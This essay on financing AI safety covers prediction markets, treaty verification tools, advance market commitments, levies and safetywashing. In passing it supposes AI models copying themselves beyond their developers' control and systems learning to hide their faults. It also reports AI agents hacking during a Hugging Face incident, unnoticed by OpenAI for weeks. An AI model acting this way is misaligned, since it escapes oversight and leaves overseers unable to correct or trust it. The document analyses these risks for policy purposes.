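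The best reply is to trade contracts on earlier warning signs, which would leave the financial system intact. For example, a contract could pay out if a government institute confirms that an AI model has copied itself to computers outside its developer's control. Suppose experts think at least 80% of AI catastrophes would follow an event like this, and prices in a well-run market imply a 5% chance that such an event happens this year. The chance of a catastrophe this year would then be at most 5% divided by 0.8, or about 6%. No market can test the experts' 80% guess, but small incidents happen often enough for a market on them to build a track record, which a market on catastrophes never could.

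Contracts on government policy have a subtler bias. Someone who believes a halt to AI development would save many lives may expect to have more use for money if a halt happens. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her in that case, she will pay up to 33 cents for a contract that has a 20% chance of paying out a dollar.

### Money tied up for years

Prediction markets can misprice distant events, even harmless ones. Suppose a contract pays $1 if something happens within ten years, and its true chance is 1%. A "no" contract will pay 99 cents on average, but a trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere would pay only 67 cents for it today. A "yes" contract is worth less than 1 cent today. If the price of "yes" is between 1 and 33 cents, no new trader has a reason to correct it.

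Long-running markets tie up traders' money, but an exchange can fix much of this problem by paying interest on the money it holds, as Kalshi began doing in 2024. A sponsor can also split a long question into yearly ones. Neither measure helps if a trader thinks the exchange may not last ten years.

### Who decides what happened?

Ordinary words can be interpreted in different ways. For example, people could disagree about whether Anthropic had paused AI training if it delayed one large training run but kept training small models. A trader who expects a generous reading will pay more than one who expects a strict reading, so the price reflects both the chance of the event and traders' guesses about how the judge will interpret the words.

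Contracts that depend on a number can still have ambiguous or manipulated results. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) reports that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. That figure was the boundary between two of the ranges people could bet on at Polymarket, so the winner depended on details such as which shares to count. Contracts on the best AI model have relied on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, so a developer that games the leaderboard also changes the result of the bet.

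Safety contracts need a trusted judge with access to the facts. A contract on whether a model can help make a biological weapon can't resolve properly if the only test results are secret. An independent auditor could supply the answer, but its staff would have valuable inside information, so they would have to stay out of the market.

### Betting on harm

Some traders can cause the events they bet on. Barba, in *When the Future Becomes a Trade*, argues that contracts on wars and health crises create a permanent opportunity to profit from large-scale harm and encourage people to watch disasters with detachment. Barba doesn't claim that the contracts cause disasters, and thinks markets inside companies are much safer because their questions rarely involve harm to the public.

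A sponsor's budget limits how much a trader could win from the sponsor by secretly causing the event. In the small market that opens at 1%, the limit is $4,605. In the market large enough to pay $1,000 for a good warning, a saboteur could win $350,000. Because a larger market increases the rewards for both research and sabotage, a sponsor should avoid most events that one trader could bring about. One exception is a contract on whether anyone will break a chatbot's safeguards, which works much like a bug bounty, provided the winner tells the developer first.

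A developer might also trade to make its product look safer. In the $1,000 market, pushing the apparent risk of an accident from 20% down to 10% would take $693 of "no" contracts. If the true risk is 20%, the developer's expected loss is only $44, far less than the cost of an advertisement. Anyone who corrects the price can expect to gain that $44, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz note that other traders stepped in during past cases of apparent manipulation in public markets. They are less likely to do so in a tiny market on a technical subject, and a policymaker who looked at the price before they corrected it would underestimate the risk.

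A market's warning can also prevent the accident it predicts. If a high price leads a developer to delay a risky model and the accident never happens, the people who bet on it lose. Traders who foresee the delay won't pay a high price. The market price therefore reflects the danger that traders expect to remain after everyone has reacted, which may be much lower than the danger if nobody acts.

### Why a conditional price can mislead

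A conditional contract is a bet on what will happen if someone makes a certain decision, and traders get their money back if that decision isn't made. Comparing the prices of such contracts for two options can make the more dangerous option look safer.

Suppose AI has an even chance of being very dangerous or fairly safe. A new law would halve the risk of a serious accident in both cases, from 20% to 10% if AI is dangerous and from 2% to 1% if it is safe. Legislators are more likely to pass the law if they see signs of danger, so its chance of passing is 80% in the dangerous case and 20% in the safe one. Accurate traders would put the risk of an accident at 8.2% if the law passes and 5.6% if it fails. The law looks harmful because it is more likely to pass if AI is dangerous.

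Making the decision at random would solve this, since the law would then pass equally often in both cases. No legislature would agree to that, but a company could do it for smaller choices, such as which of two monitoring tools to try on each of its projects. Ford avoided the problem by asking employees to predict how focus groups would react to new car features and then showing every feature to a focus group, whatever the predictions. It later cited the market when it dropped plans for an in-car vacuum cleaner.

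Barba objects more broadly that letting markets make decisions favours whatever people can price. A contract can easily track the number of accidents, but not whether a rule treats people fairly. This is a good reason to treat a price as one piece of evidence among several.

### Forecasting without betting

Metaculus collects forecasts from volunteers and scores them publicly, while Manifold uses play money. Neither gives people much reason to cause harm for profit, and participants can answer a question about 2050 without locking up their savings. Schwarz reports that Manifold had more than 8,000 monthly traders in August 2024, so plenty of people will forecast for enjoyment or reputation. They may still neglect dull questions, but a sponsor can draw attention to these with prizes. A large award for first place encourages extreme forecasts, which Google avoided by awarding raffle tickets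 in proportion to each trader's winnings.

Tournaments can even pay forecasters immediately for predictions about human extinction. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that rewarded people on some long-range questions for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. Forecasters with strong records on other topics gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. However, this scoring method rewards agreement with a group that may be wrong. The skilled forecasters also gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it about 9%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

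A sponsor with $10,000 to spend on AI forecasts should probably start with a survey, which is cheap and often nearly as accurate as a market. The sponsor could then subsidise a few markets on warning signs where the experts disagree and the answer will be public within a year. The money would go further if AI systems did the research, because a $1,000 reward isn't needed when studying a question costs a few dollars. But the forum post raises the possibility that AI companies will have both the best information and the best trading systems. If so, much of the subsidy would go to the companies it was meant to help monitor.

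## Who could pay for safety work that has no customer?

A sponsor can subsidise a forecast for a few thousand dollars, but some safety work costs millions and has no obvious buyer. Tools for checking compliance with an AI treaty are a clear example. If the US and China agreed to limit the training of new models, each would want proof that the other was complying. But they don't have much reason to pay for the tools before there is a treaty, and they may not want to sign a treaty they can't check.

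In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that governments can't yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. One scheme would need monitoring hardware in data centres, plus a separate data centre, inspected by both sides, that could run checks without exposing secrets. Tom Milton estimates in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that the world has spent less than £15 million on this kind of research and has about 15 engineers working on it full-time. Milton runs Amodo, which builds verification hardware and would benefit from more funding.

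Incident data has a similar problem, since a company that has had an accident may prefer to keep the records private. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face hack used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the credits used in this investigation of its own agents.

Nobody can yet sell audits at the highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, and competitors might copy the methods of a firm that invented them. Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, governments and AI companies to fund the research, and the leading developers to volunteer for early trials.

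### Paying for effort or for results

Funders can give a team a grant to try something, or offer a prize that they pay only if somebody succeeds. They can also make an *advance market commitment*, which is a promise to buy a product that meets a specification, usually before anyone has made it or built enough factories to supply it.

| Instrument | When the money arrives | Who loses if the work fails | What can go wrong |
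|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Before or during the work | The funder | The funder picks the wrong team |
| Prize | After someone wins | The entrants | Small teams can't afford to enter, or the winner abandons the product |
| Advance market commitment | As customers buy the product | The developer | The specification rewards the wrong product |
| Government procurement | On delivery or in stages | Depends on the contract | The government buys only what it needs itself |
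| Tax relief | After the company spends money | The company and taxpayers | Companies relabel ordinary work as safety |

An industry levy could fund any of these except tax relief, and developers pay it even if the work fails.

Grants suit work such as AAL-4 audit methods, because nobody can yet describe the finished product. A prize works better when success is easy to recognise. For example, a government could offer $1 million to the first team that secretly trains a model on computers fitted with a verification tool.

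Procurement can create customers for services that already exist. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require audits of the frontier AI they buy, with stricter rules for health and defence. That would help auditors, but not developers of tools that check compliance with a treaty, because buyers such as hospitals have no use for those tools.

### How the vaccine commitment worked

The best-known advance market commitment paid for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. A vaccine existed, but poor countries couldn't afford it. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, describe how the scheme worked:

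1. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion.
2. Manufacturers competed for ten-year contracts to supply vaccines to 73 countries for no more than $3.50 a dose.
3. Each manufacturer's share of the fund depended on how much it agreed to supply. The expected need was 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million secured 15% of the money, or $225 million.
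4. The fund paid this out as a bonus on the company's early sales.

The bonus was another $3.50, so the manufacturer received $7 a dose until its $225 million share ran out. That share covered the bonus on about 64 million of the 300 million doses it had promised over ten years.

The promise had to come early because a manufacturer has little bargaining power once it has built a factory. Buyers can then push the price down until it no longer covers the investment, and a company that expects this may never build. Tying the money to capacity also mattered, because if the fund had just paid a bonus on every dose, a single manufacturer with a small factory could have slowly collected all of it.

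### What did the $1.5 billion achieve?

Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the programme, report that its vaccines reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. That shows the vaccines were valuable, but some of those children would have received them anyway. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no valid way to tell what would have happened without the programme.

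Their best comparison is with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same countries received over a similar period without an advance commitment. Coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine in those countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster. If it had caught up as slowly as rotavirus coverage did, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. But the two diseases differ, and the final evaluation published by Gavi, the vaccine alliance that ran the scheme, says demand might have been high even without the commitment.

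The evidence that the scheme produced new vaccines is much weaker. Two suitable vaccines were already in advanced development when donors chose the disease, according to an earlier evaluation from Gavi. The final evaluation found no evidence that the commitment sped up research on other candidates, although it encouraged manufacturers to develop vials holding several doses, which cut costs.

The price was controversial too. *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines* (Light, 2005) had objected to an earlier plan to promise companies revenues like those of major Western drugs. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity that campaigns for cheaper vaccines, calculates in its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) that 82% of the money went to Pfizer and GSK. It also says that the designers knew too little about production costs to negotiate a good price. Despite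 the subsidies, shortages reached 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014.

Kremer and colleagues reply that overpaying only wastes money, which is better than making an offer so low that it can lead to deaths. In one of their calculations, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4% risk that manufacturers would refuse $2. They concede that at least one manufacturer would probably have accepted less than $3.50, since both stayed when the price fell to $2.90.

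The vaccine case is therefore good evidence for using these commitments to expand production, but not to invent things. Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines, is more encouraging about invention. It placed $29.2 billion of orders, many before the vaccines were approved, and the first vaccine it funded arrived in December 2020. But *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* (Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim, 2025) points out that demand was already enormous and that the vaccines relied on decades of publicly funded research. The paper recommends combining purchase commitments with research grants, which seems sensible for AI verification because much of the technology is still experimental.

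### Writing a specification for an AI tool

A buyer who promises to pay for a verification tool that doesn't exist yet has to define what it must do. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* gives three examples of what a tool might prove: that computers are running models but not training them, that a model in use is one that has passed certain tests, or that training follows an agreed procedure. The specification below is for the first example and uses invented numbers.

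| Part | Draft requirement | Why it is hard to define |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The chips ran approved models for 30 days and trained none | Developers also run models to produce training data |
| Detection | Catches 95% of attempts to divert 3% of the computing to training | The test attacks may be weaker than a government's |
| False alarms | At most one per data centre per year | Many data centres would still produce frequent alarms |
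| Secrecy | Reveals no model weights or customer data | Traffic and power use can reveal business activity |
| Trust | Both governments can inspect the design and take devices apart | Inspectors may miss a fault hidden in a chip |
| Burden | Slows the computers by at most 3% | New chips may change the result |

Amodo is building a pilot that records the data passing through a rack of AI chips so that a verifier can rerun some of the work. If 3% of the recorded answers didn't come from the approved model, rerunning 100 randomly chosen answers would catch at least one of those about 95% of the time. But this check would miss training that produced no recorded answers, so the tool would also have to measure power use or find another way to account for the chips' time.

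The first row is probably the hardest. Developers often train a new model on text or computer code that an existing model has written. The chips generating this material are only running an approved model, so they would pass the test while doing much of the computation needed to build a more dangerous one. A stricter definition would have to distinguish an answer meant for a customer from one meant for training, but the two can be identical.

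False alarms could also wreck a treaty. If each of 1,000 data centres produced one a year, governments would face almost three accusations of cheating every day. A stricter threshold for raising an alarm would reduce these but let more real violations through, and the right balance depends as much on diplomacy as on engineering.

No tool of this kind can find a secret data centre either, so governments would still need satellite images and intelligence to do that. Harack and colleagues also assume that developers will be able to train models across many small sites, so monitoring only the largest sites wouldn't be enough.

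An independent test could settle some of the disputes about payment. Lucid Computing, a startup, has a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification tools, controls the test plan and publishes the failures. A funder could pay only for tools that survive such attacks. As another safeguard, vaccine buyers made countries pay part of the cost so that donors didn't waste money on products nobody wanted. A data centre owner who had to pay 10% of a tool's price would have some reason to reject a bad one, though an owner who wanted to cheat might reject a good one.

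A developer of treaty tools also faces a political risk that vaccine makers did not. Suppose a government promises $20,000 for each of the first 5,000 racks of chips that use an approved tool, or $100 million in all. If the treaty talks collapse, nobody might install the tool, and its developer would earn nothing even though the tool works. The government could reduce this risk by promising to equip 1,000 of its own racks even if the talks fail. Britain did something similar between 1988 and 1990, when it held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to learn whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets.

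### What a levy would raise

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). A levy of 0.1% would raise

*$50 billion × 0.001 = $50 million a year*

If OpenAI passed the whole cost on to customers, a $20 subscription would rise by 2 cents. Yet one year's payment would be about two and a half times Milton's upper estimate of total spending so far on treaty verification research.

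The sum looks smaller beside the budget of a large public institute. In October 2026, Britain gave its AI Security Institute an extra £120 million (about $160 million), according to *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News. The levy on OpenAI would take just over three years to raise that much. A levy on every large developer could raise it sooner, as could a higher rate.

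Koivula and Tlaie suggest charging companies 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that a leading developer would pay $10 million to $50 million a year. Capital spending is a better measure than revenue for a company that builds a powerful model but sells little access to it. Revenue is easier to check when a company sells only AI, but at Google or Microsoft, officials would have to decide how much of the revenue from search or office software to count.

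Who controls the money matters as much as the rate. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to bring the first contributors together. A non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. A fund for research would need as much independence from developers as one for audits. Developers might pay for better defences against jailbreaks but not for tools that could enforce a limit on their own training. If contributions were voluntary, they could also stop paying when they disliked a project.

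A government could make the levy compulsory, but it might then spend the money on something more popular. China might also distrust a treaty verification tool that an American agency had funded and designed. As a compromise, a law could set the levy's rate and purposes while an independent board chose the projects. Developers could advise the board on technical questions but would have no veto. Foreign experts could help design the verification tools and test them by attacking them.

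### Who is paying now?

Britain announced the extra money for its AI Security Institute as part of a package of about £600 million, which also included £60 million for AI research and government contracts and a £15 million prize for AI solutions to public policy problems. The prize will focus on healthcare at first, so it isn't a safety prize. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists helping British AI firms grow and protecting the country from threats among the package's aims.

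*ARIA Scaling Trust*, a call for proposals from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, offers grants of £200,000 to £2 million for open-source tools that help AI agents negotiate with one another and verify what they have agreed. It also offers a multimillion-pound prize pool for the teams that do best in open competitions. The programme is part of a wider initiative worth nearly £50 million. The tools are meant for agreements between agents, but some of the techniques might also be useful for agreements between countries.

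The AI Security Institute also leads the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems safe and under control. The project has £27 million in total funding across eight countries, according to Granted AI, a website that lists grants. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million and Microsoft provided further support, according to a government announcement reproduced on the site.

These programmes and the philanthropic grants to groups such as FAR.AI and Epoch AI add up to a substantial sum, but much of it supports general research. Milton wants the AI Security Institute to create a dedicated verification team and fund outside groups, and argues that even a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead.

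### Rewards while regulation is stalled

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) argues that American policymakers should reward safety because they are reluctant to impose new restrictions. It proposes tax credits for safety research, preference in government purchasing, a tax break for customers who use certified AI, and a presidential medal. Illinois has since required audits, but Congress hasn't passed a law on frontier AI, so the argument still has some force at the federal level. Arbel also expects the rewards to produce better safety methods, which would make later regulation more effective.

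The main precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave companies tax credits for work on rare diseases. Drug companies already had money, but the credits changed where they spent it. Arbel thinks AI companies need a similar incentive, and notes that OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time but gave it only 1% to 2%.

In the earlier audit example, a developer would gain $6 million from a $10 million audit. A 45% tax credit would reduce the developer's cost to $5.5 million, so it would buy the audit. Society would still gain $20 million, ignoring the cost of collecting taxes. Unlike a fine for having no audit, the credit wouldn't make a minimal audit more attractive than a thorough one in that example.

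The credit would also pay for work that companies already do. If a developer spends $100 million a year on safety and the credit persuades it to spend another $10 million, taxpayers give up $49.5 million to get $10 million of extra work. A credit for new spending alone would cost $4.5 million, but it would give the company a stronger reason to relabel other research as safety. Relabelling would often be easy, because scores on many safety tests improve as a model becomes more capable. Arbel proposes independent checks and doubts that rich companies would design elaborate schemes for modest subsidies, but a company could relabel a project without an elaborate scheme.

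Rewarding safety work with prestige is cheaper. Arbel cites an official analysis that found benefits of about $820 for every dollar spent on the Baldrige Award, an American prize for well-run organisations. The true effect could be much smaller, because the agency that manages the award commissioned the analysis and good companies may be more likely to apply. But a medal for safety work would cost so little that it might still be worthwhile.

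A more basic objection is that developers should pay to control the risks they create. Subsidies would make taxpayers cover part of a normal business cost, much as MSF complains that vaccine donors paid large companies more than necessary. This objection is strong for audits of a company's own models and investigations of its own accidents, but weaker for treaty tools, which governments would use and which would protect people everywhere. Even for those tools, a levy could fund much of the early research without taxpayer money.

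## Can a profitable safety industry make AI development riskier?

Subsidies, levies and prizes rest on the assumption that more safety work makes AI safer. Schmied (2026) warns in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* that misleading or not very useful work could create a false sense of security. Schmied tentatively estimates a chance of about 60% that AI safety has done more good than harm so far.

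A profitable safety industry could do harm even if none of its auditors were lenient. It could encourage companies to take more risks, sell the appearance of safety, replace work that developers would have paid for anyway, or lobby for rules that favor its products.

### Safeguards that invite more risk

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safeguard makes an activity safer. For example, a developer might buy a monitoring tool that makes accidents with its AI agent less likely, then release the agent sooner or let it do more dangerous work.

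Suppose companies use an agent a million times a year, and one use in 100,000 causes a serious accident, so they can expect ten accidents. A safeguard halves the risk per use, but the agent now seems safe enough for new tasks and companies use it three times as often:

*½ × 3 = 1.5*

Total risk rises by half, to 15 accidents a year. It would have fallen only if use had less than doubled.

Society might still be better off. If each use is worth $10 and each accident costs $500,000, the net benefit rises from $5 million to $22.5 million. But if each accident costs more than $4 million, the extra use does more harm than good. Risk compensation is therefore a bigger worry for catastrophes than for ordinary errors.

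Coal mining provides an early example. Humphry Davy's safety lamp of 1815 enclosed the flame in wire gauze to keep it from igniting gas. Twenty years later, a parliamentary committee reported that accidents had increased since the lamp's introduction. The lamp had encouraged owners to work seams they had previously closed as too dangerous. In 1835, an explosion killed 102 men and boys in a Wallsend mine, in a seam that miners could work only with the lamp. Risk compensation probably explains only part of the increase, because the lamp was also unsafe if a single wire in the gauze broke, and many mines had poor ventilation.

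Banks are a closer match for AI developers, because in both cases companies make the decisions. *Risk Management, Capital Structure and Lending at Banks* (Cebenoyan and Strahan, 2004) found that banks that managed their credit risk by both buying and selling loans held less capital than other banks and made more risky loans. The paper concluded that better risk management would probably lead to more lending without making banks safer.

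The evidence on whether individuals take more risks when they are better protected is mixed. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman claimed that drivers had cancelled out the benefits of American car safety standards by driving more aggressively. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on HIV prevention, notes that later research found his results were wrong. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites a meta-analysis in which helmets reduced cyclists' injuries, with limited evidence of negative effects, and a study in which men, but not women, cycled faster with a helmet.

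*Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) found that people wearing an eye tracker mounted on a helmet scored higher on laboratory measures of risk taking than people wearing one mounted on a baseball cap, even though there was no danger for the helmet to protect them from. This suggests that safety equipment can affect behaviour without deliberate calculation, but a laboratory task is very different from a decision to release an AI model.

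People can respond to a safeguard by taking more risk only if they notice it. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* gives the example that people may drive faster with better brakes, but not because of a shatterproof windscreen. AI safeguards are probably more like brakes, because companies often buy them to release a product. ElevenLabs, for example, attributes confidence to certification.

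Faster development isn't always more dangerous, though. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a technology race in which rewarding developers for following safety measures can speed up development while keeping their choices safe. Risk also depends on where companies use an agent. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) endorses the engineering view that safety can be evaluated only in the context of use. A certificate could therefore name the tasks it covers and lapse when a client moves the agent to riskier ones.

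### Selling what buyers can see

Safetywashing means presenting work as a safety gain when it adds little or no safety. Buyers who can't judge safety directly may reward a high score, a seal or a quick certification, which gives suppliers a reason to pursue those instead of safety. For example, *The Competence Shadow* (2026) reports that sellers of AI-powered safety analysis claim to cut certification effort by 60 to 80%. A buyer can easily check whether the analysis saved that much work, but not whether it missed a hazard.

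In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general capability. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical.

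| Safety test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Progress in supervising AI on long documents | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful, power-seeking behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
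| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first three safety tests were barely distinct from capability tests. A developer could raise its scores on those three by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety. More capable models did worse on the last two safety tests.

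Those models are now obsolete, but later testing has found some of the same problems. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to other tests with the same label. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, and whether it refuses too many harmless ones, did measure something distinct.

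BBQ, a widely used bias test, shows how a safety test can end up measuring reasoning. In one question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might one that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues find that accuracy on BBQ is more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests, yet BBQ is often the only bias test companies report results from for new commercial models.

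Tests of AI agents have different weaknesses. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks models to identify unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets a headline score of

*2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69*

That beats five of the 21 models with valid results. A company could sell a monitor that raised an alarm at everything and truthfully advertise its score, so buyers should also ask about false alarms.

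More capable models aren't consistently safer on the agent tests either. Wang and colleagues found that general knowledge was related to success at ordinary tasks but almost unrelated to resisting jailbreaks. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous actions, found a correlation of about 0.10 between capability and safety. The risk of safetywashing, or presenting general capability gains as safety progress, therefore depends heavily on the test, and tests of knowledge seem more vulnerable than tests of behavior.

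A model can also score well because of safeguards outside it. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores because a filter blocked every attack before it reached the models. The filter protects customers, but the result doesn't show how either model would behave without it.

Improving a model's capabilities can make a product safer, since a chatbot that gets more facts right misleads fewer people. But developers would make those improvements anyway, so a foundation or government that pays for them as safety work gets very little extra safety for its money.

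### Paying for work that would have happened anyway

If a donor pays for safety work that a developer would have bought for commercial reasons, the developer can spend less on it. An argument circulated among AI safety donors in 2026 that much of this funding may achieve little. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million on red-teaming, and developers would otherwise have spent $8 million on it. The foundation has added only $2 million of safety work, and developers can spend the $8 million they saved on faster development.

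The argument assumes that outside safety work closely replaces what developers would do themselves, and that developers respond by cutting their safety budgets. This is plausible for routine product testing, much as companies in the earlier model of security sharing spent less when a rival shared its knowledge. But an audit can make a developer spend more if it finds faults that the developer has to fix. The argument hardly applies to treaty verification tools, which developers have little reason to fund.

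Donors also heard a more troubling version of the argument, in which safety work could remove warning signs. Visible accidents alarm companies, governments and the public, who put more effort into safety. Accidents then become rarer, people worry less, and the effort fades. Safety work therefore matches the danger people can see, which could be much smaller than the real danger if AI systems learn to hide their faults. On this view, fixing today's visible faults could prevent the kind of scare that would lead to a strict law or a treaty.

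Whether this is a good reason to leave a fault alone depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a safeguard would prevent an accident that costs $50 million. If the accident happened, there would be a 10% chance that it led to a law halving a 1% risk of a $100 billion disaster. The accident would then have an expected benefit of

*0.10 × 0.5 × 0.01 × $100 billion = $50 million*

The expected benefit of the accident equals its cost. If the chance of getting the law were 2%, the benefit would be only $10 million, and preventing the accident would clearly be better. The calculation also assumes that a frightened legislature would pass a good law.

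Preventing harm also has value in itself. The victims of an accident never agreed to serve as a warning, and nobody can ensure that the accident will be large enough to get attention but small enough to recover from. Faults can also go unnoticed and so provide no warning. After the Hugging Face incident, the newsletter Interconnects pointed out that in some cases OpenAI had not known about its agents' hacks for weeks.

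Audits and incident reports can provide warnings before anyone is harmed, if someone publishes the findings. The argument that a profitable safety industry makes AI development riskier is therefore strongest against services that remove the symptoms of a fault without reporting it, and much weaker against services that reveal faults.

### Lobbying for rules that suit the seller

Companies that help others comply with a law earn more or less depending on the law's details, so they have a reason to lobby for rules that require their product and against anything that would make compliance simple or free.

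The American tax software industry is a well-documented case. In 2002, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed not to build its own free online filing service, and in return software companies offered free filing to many taxpayers. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2019 that Intuit, which makes TurboTax, had fought for about two decades to stop the government from making filing simple and free. Intuit argued that a tax collector shouldn't also prepare people's returns, which is a reasonable concern, but it also had a large business to protect. At the end of 2019, the IRS dropped its promise not to build a filing service.

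AI compliance companies could similarly benefit from the wrong kind of rule. Suppose one sells a simple annual check for $20,000. A law requiring the check for 10,000 businesses that use AI would create a market worth $200 million a year, compared with $120,000 if the law covered only six frontier developers. The seller might therefore prefer light rules for many businesses to strict rules for a few developers. This is a prediction from the incentives, not evidence that any AI assurance company has lobbied this way. But such lobbying would be harmful if it led to the kind of weak rule that backfires in the model by Laufer and colleagues.

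A seller may also lobby for a good rule. SawStop makes table saws with blades that stop almost instantly when they touch skin. In 2003, its founders asked American regulators to require similar technology on new table saws. The rule could have prevented many amputations, but it would also have benefited SawStop, which held patents on the technology. SawStop later used its patents to get a competing Bosch saw barred from import.

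Some founders and investors think the danger of safetywashing is a reason for safety-minded people to enter the market, since customers would otherwise have to choose among less careful suppliers. Working for a non-profit or government wouldn't avoid the problem, because these also depend on people who may prefer reassuring results. Investors who own shares in safety companies might also support oversight that the rest of the industry opposes.

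The history of seat belts gives some support to this view. According to Arbel, Ford offered seat belts for $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive edge. Volvo introduced the three-point belt in 1959, let its rivals use the design, and became famous for safety. It made the belt standard nine years before American law required seat belts in new cars. But Volvo could afford to give the design away because it made its money from cars. A startup that sells only safety tools would find it much harder to give them away.

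A company founded with good intentions may also abandon them to satisfy its investors. Founders can reduce this risk by registering the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must legally consider its stated purpose as well as profit. This gives the directors more freedom to turn down a harmful contract, but a company that is running out of money may still accept one.

### How to tell a useful safety industry from a harmful one

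Sales figures can't distinguish these outcomes, because both kinds of industry would grow. Regulators, insurers and researchers could look for other signs:

| What to check | Sign of a useful industry | Sign of a harmful industry |
|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents | The total falls | The rate per use falls but the total rises |
| Use after certification | Clients get a new check before riskier uses | Clients rely on the old certificate |
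| Developers' own safety budgets | They hold steady or grow when outside money arrives | They shrink |
| Audit results | Some clients fail, and the public can find out why | Nearly everyone passes, and faults stay private |
| Lobbying | Sellers support free public tests and simpler compliance | Sellers oppose anything that would reduce their sales |

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) finds that eight safety benchmarks measure different abilities, and recommends reporting a separate score for each ability and justifying the weights in any combined score. A seller could also report how closely each result correlates with general capability, and test a model both with and without its filters.

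It would be even better to check whether products with high scores go on to have fewer accidents, which insurers could do by comparing scores with later claims. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, found that 68% relied on single exchanges with a model, which is a poor way to test an agent that works for hours.

Accident figures can mislead too, because better monitoring reveals incidents that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. A rise in reports during a safety industry's first few years could therefore be a good sign. Recording who discovered each incident, and how much damage it had done by then, would help in interpreting the figures. The industry is probably doing its job if developers and their auditors find a growing share of incidents before anyone is hurt, and probably isn't if victims keep finding them first.
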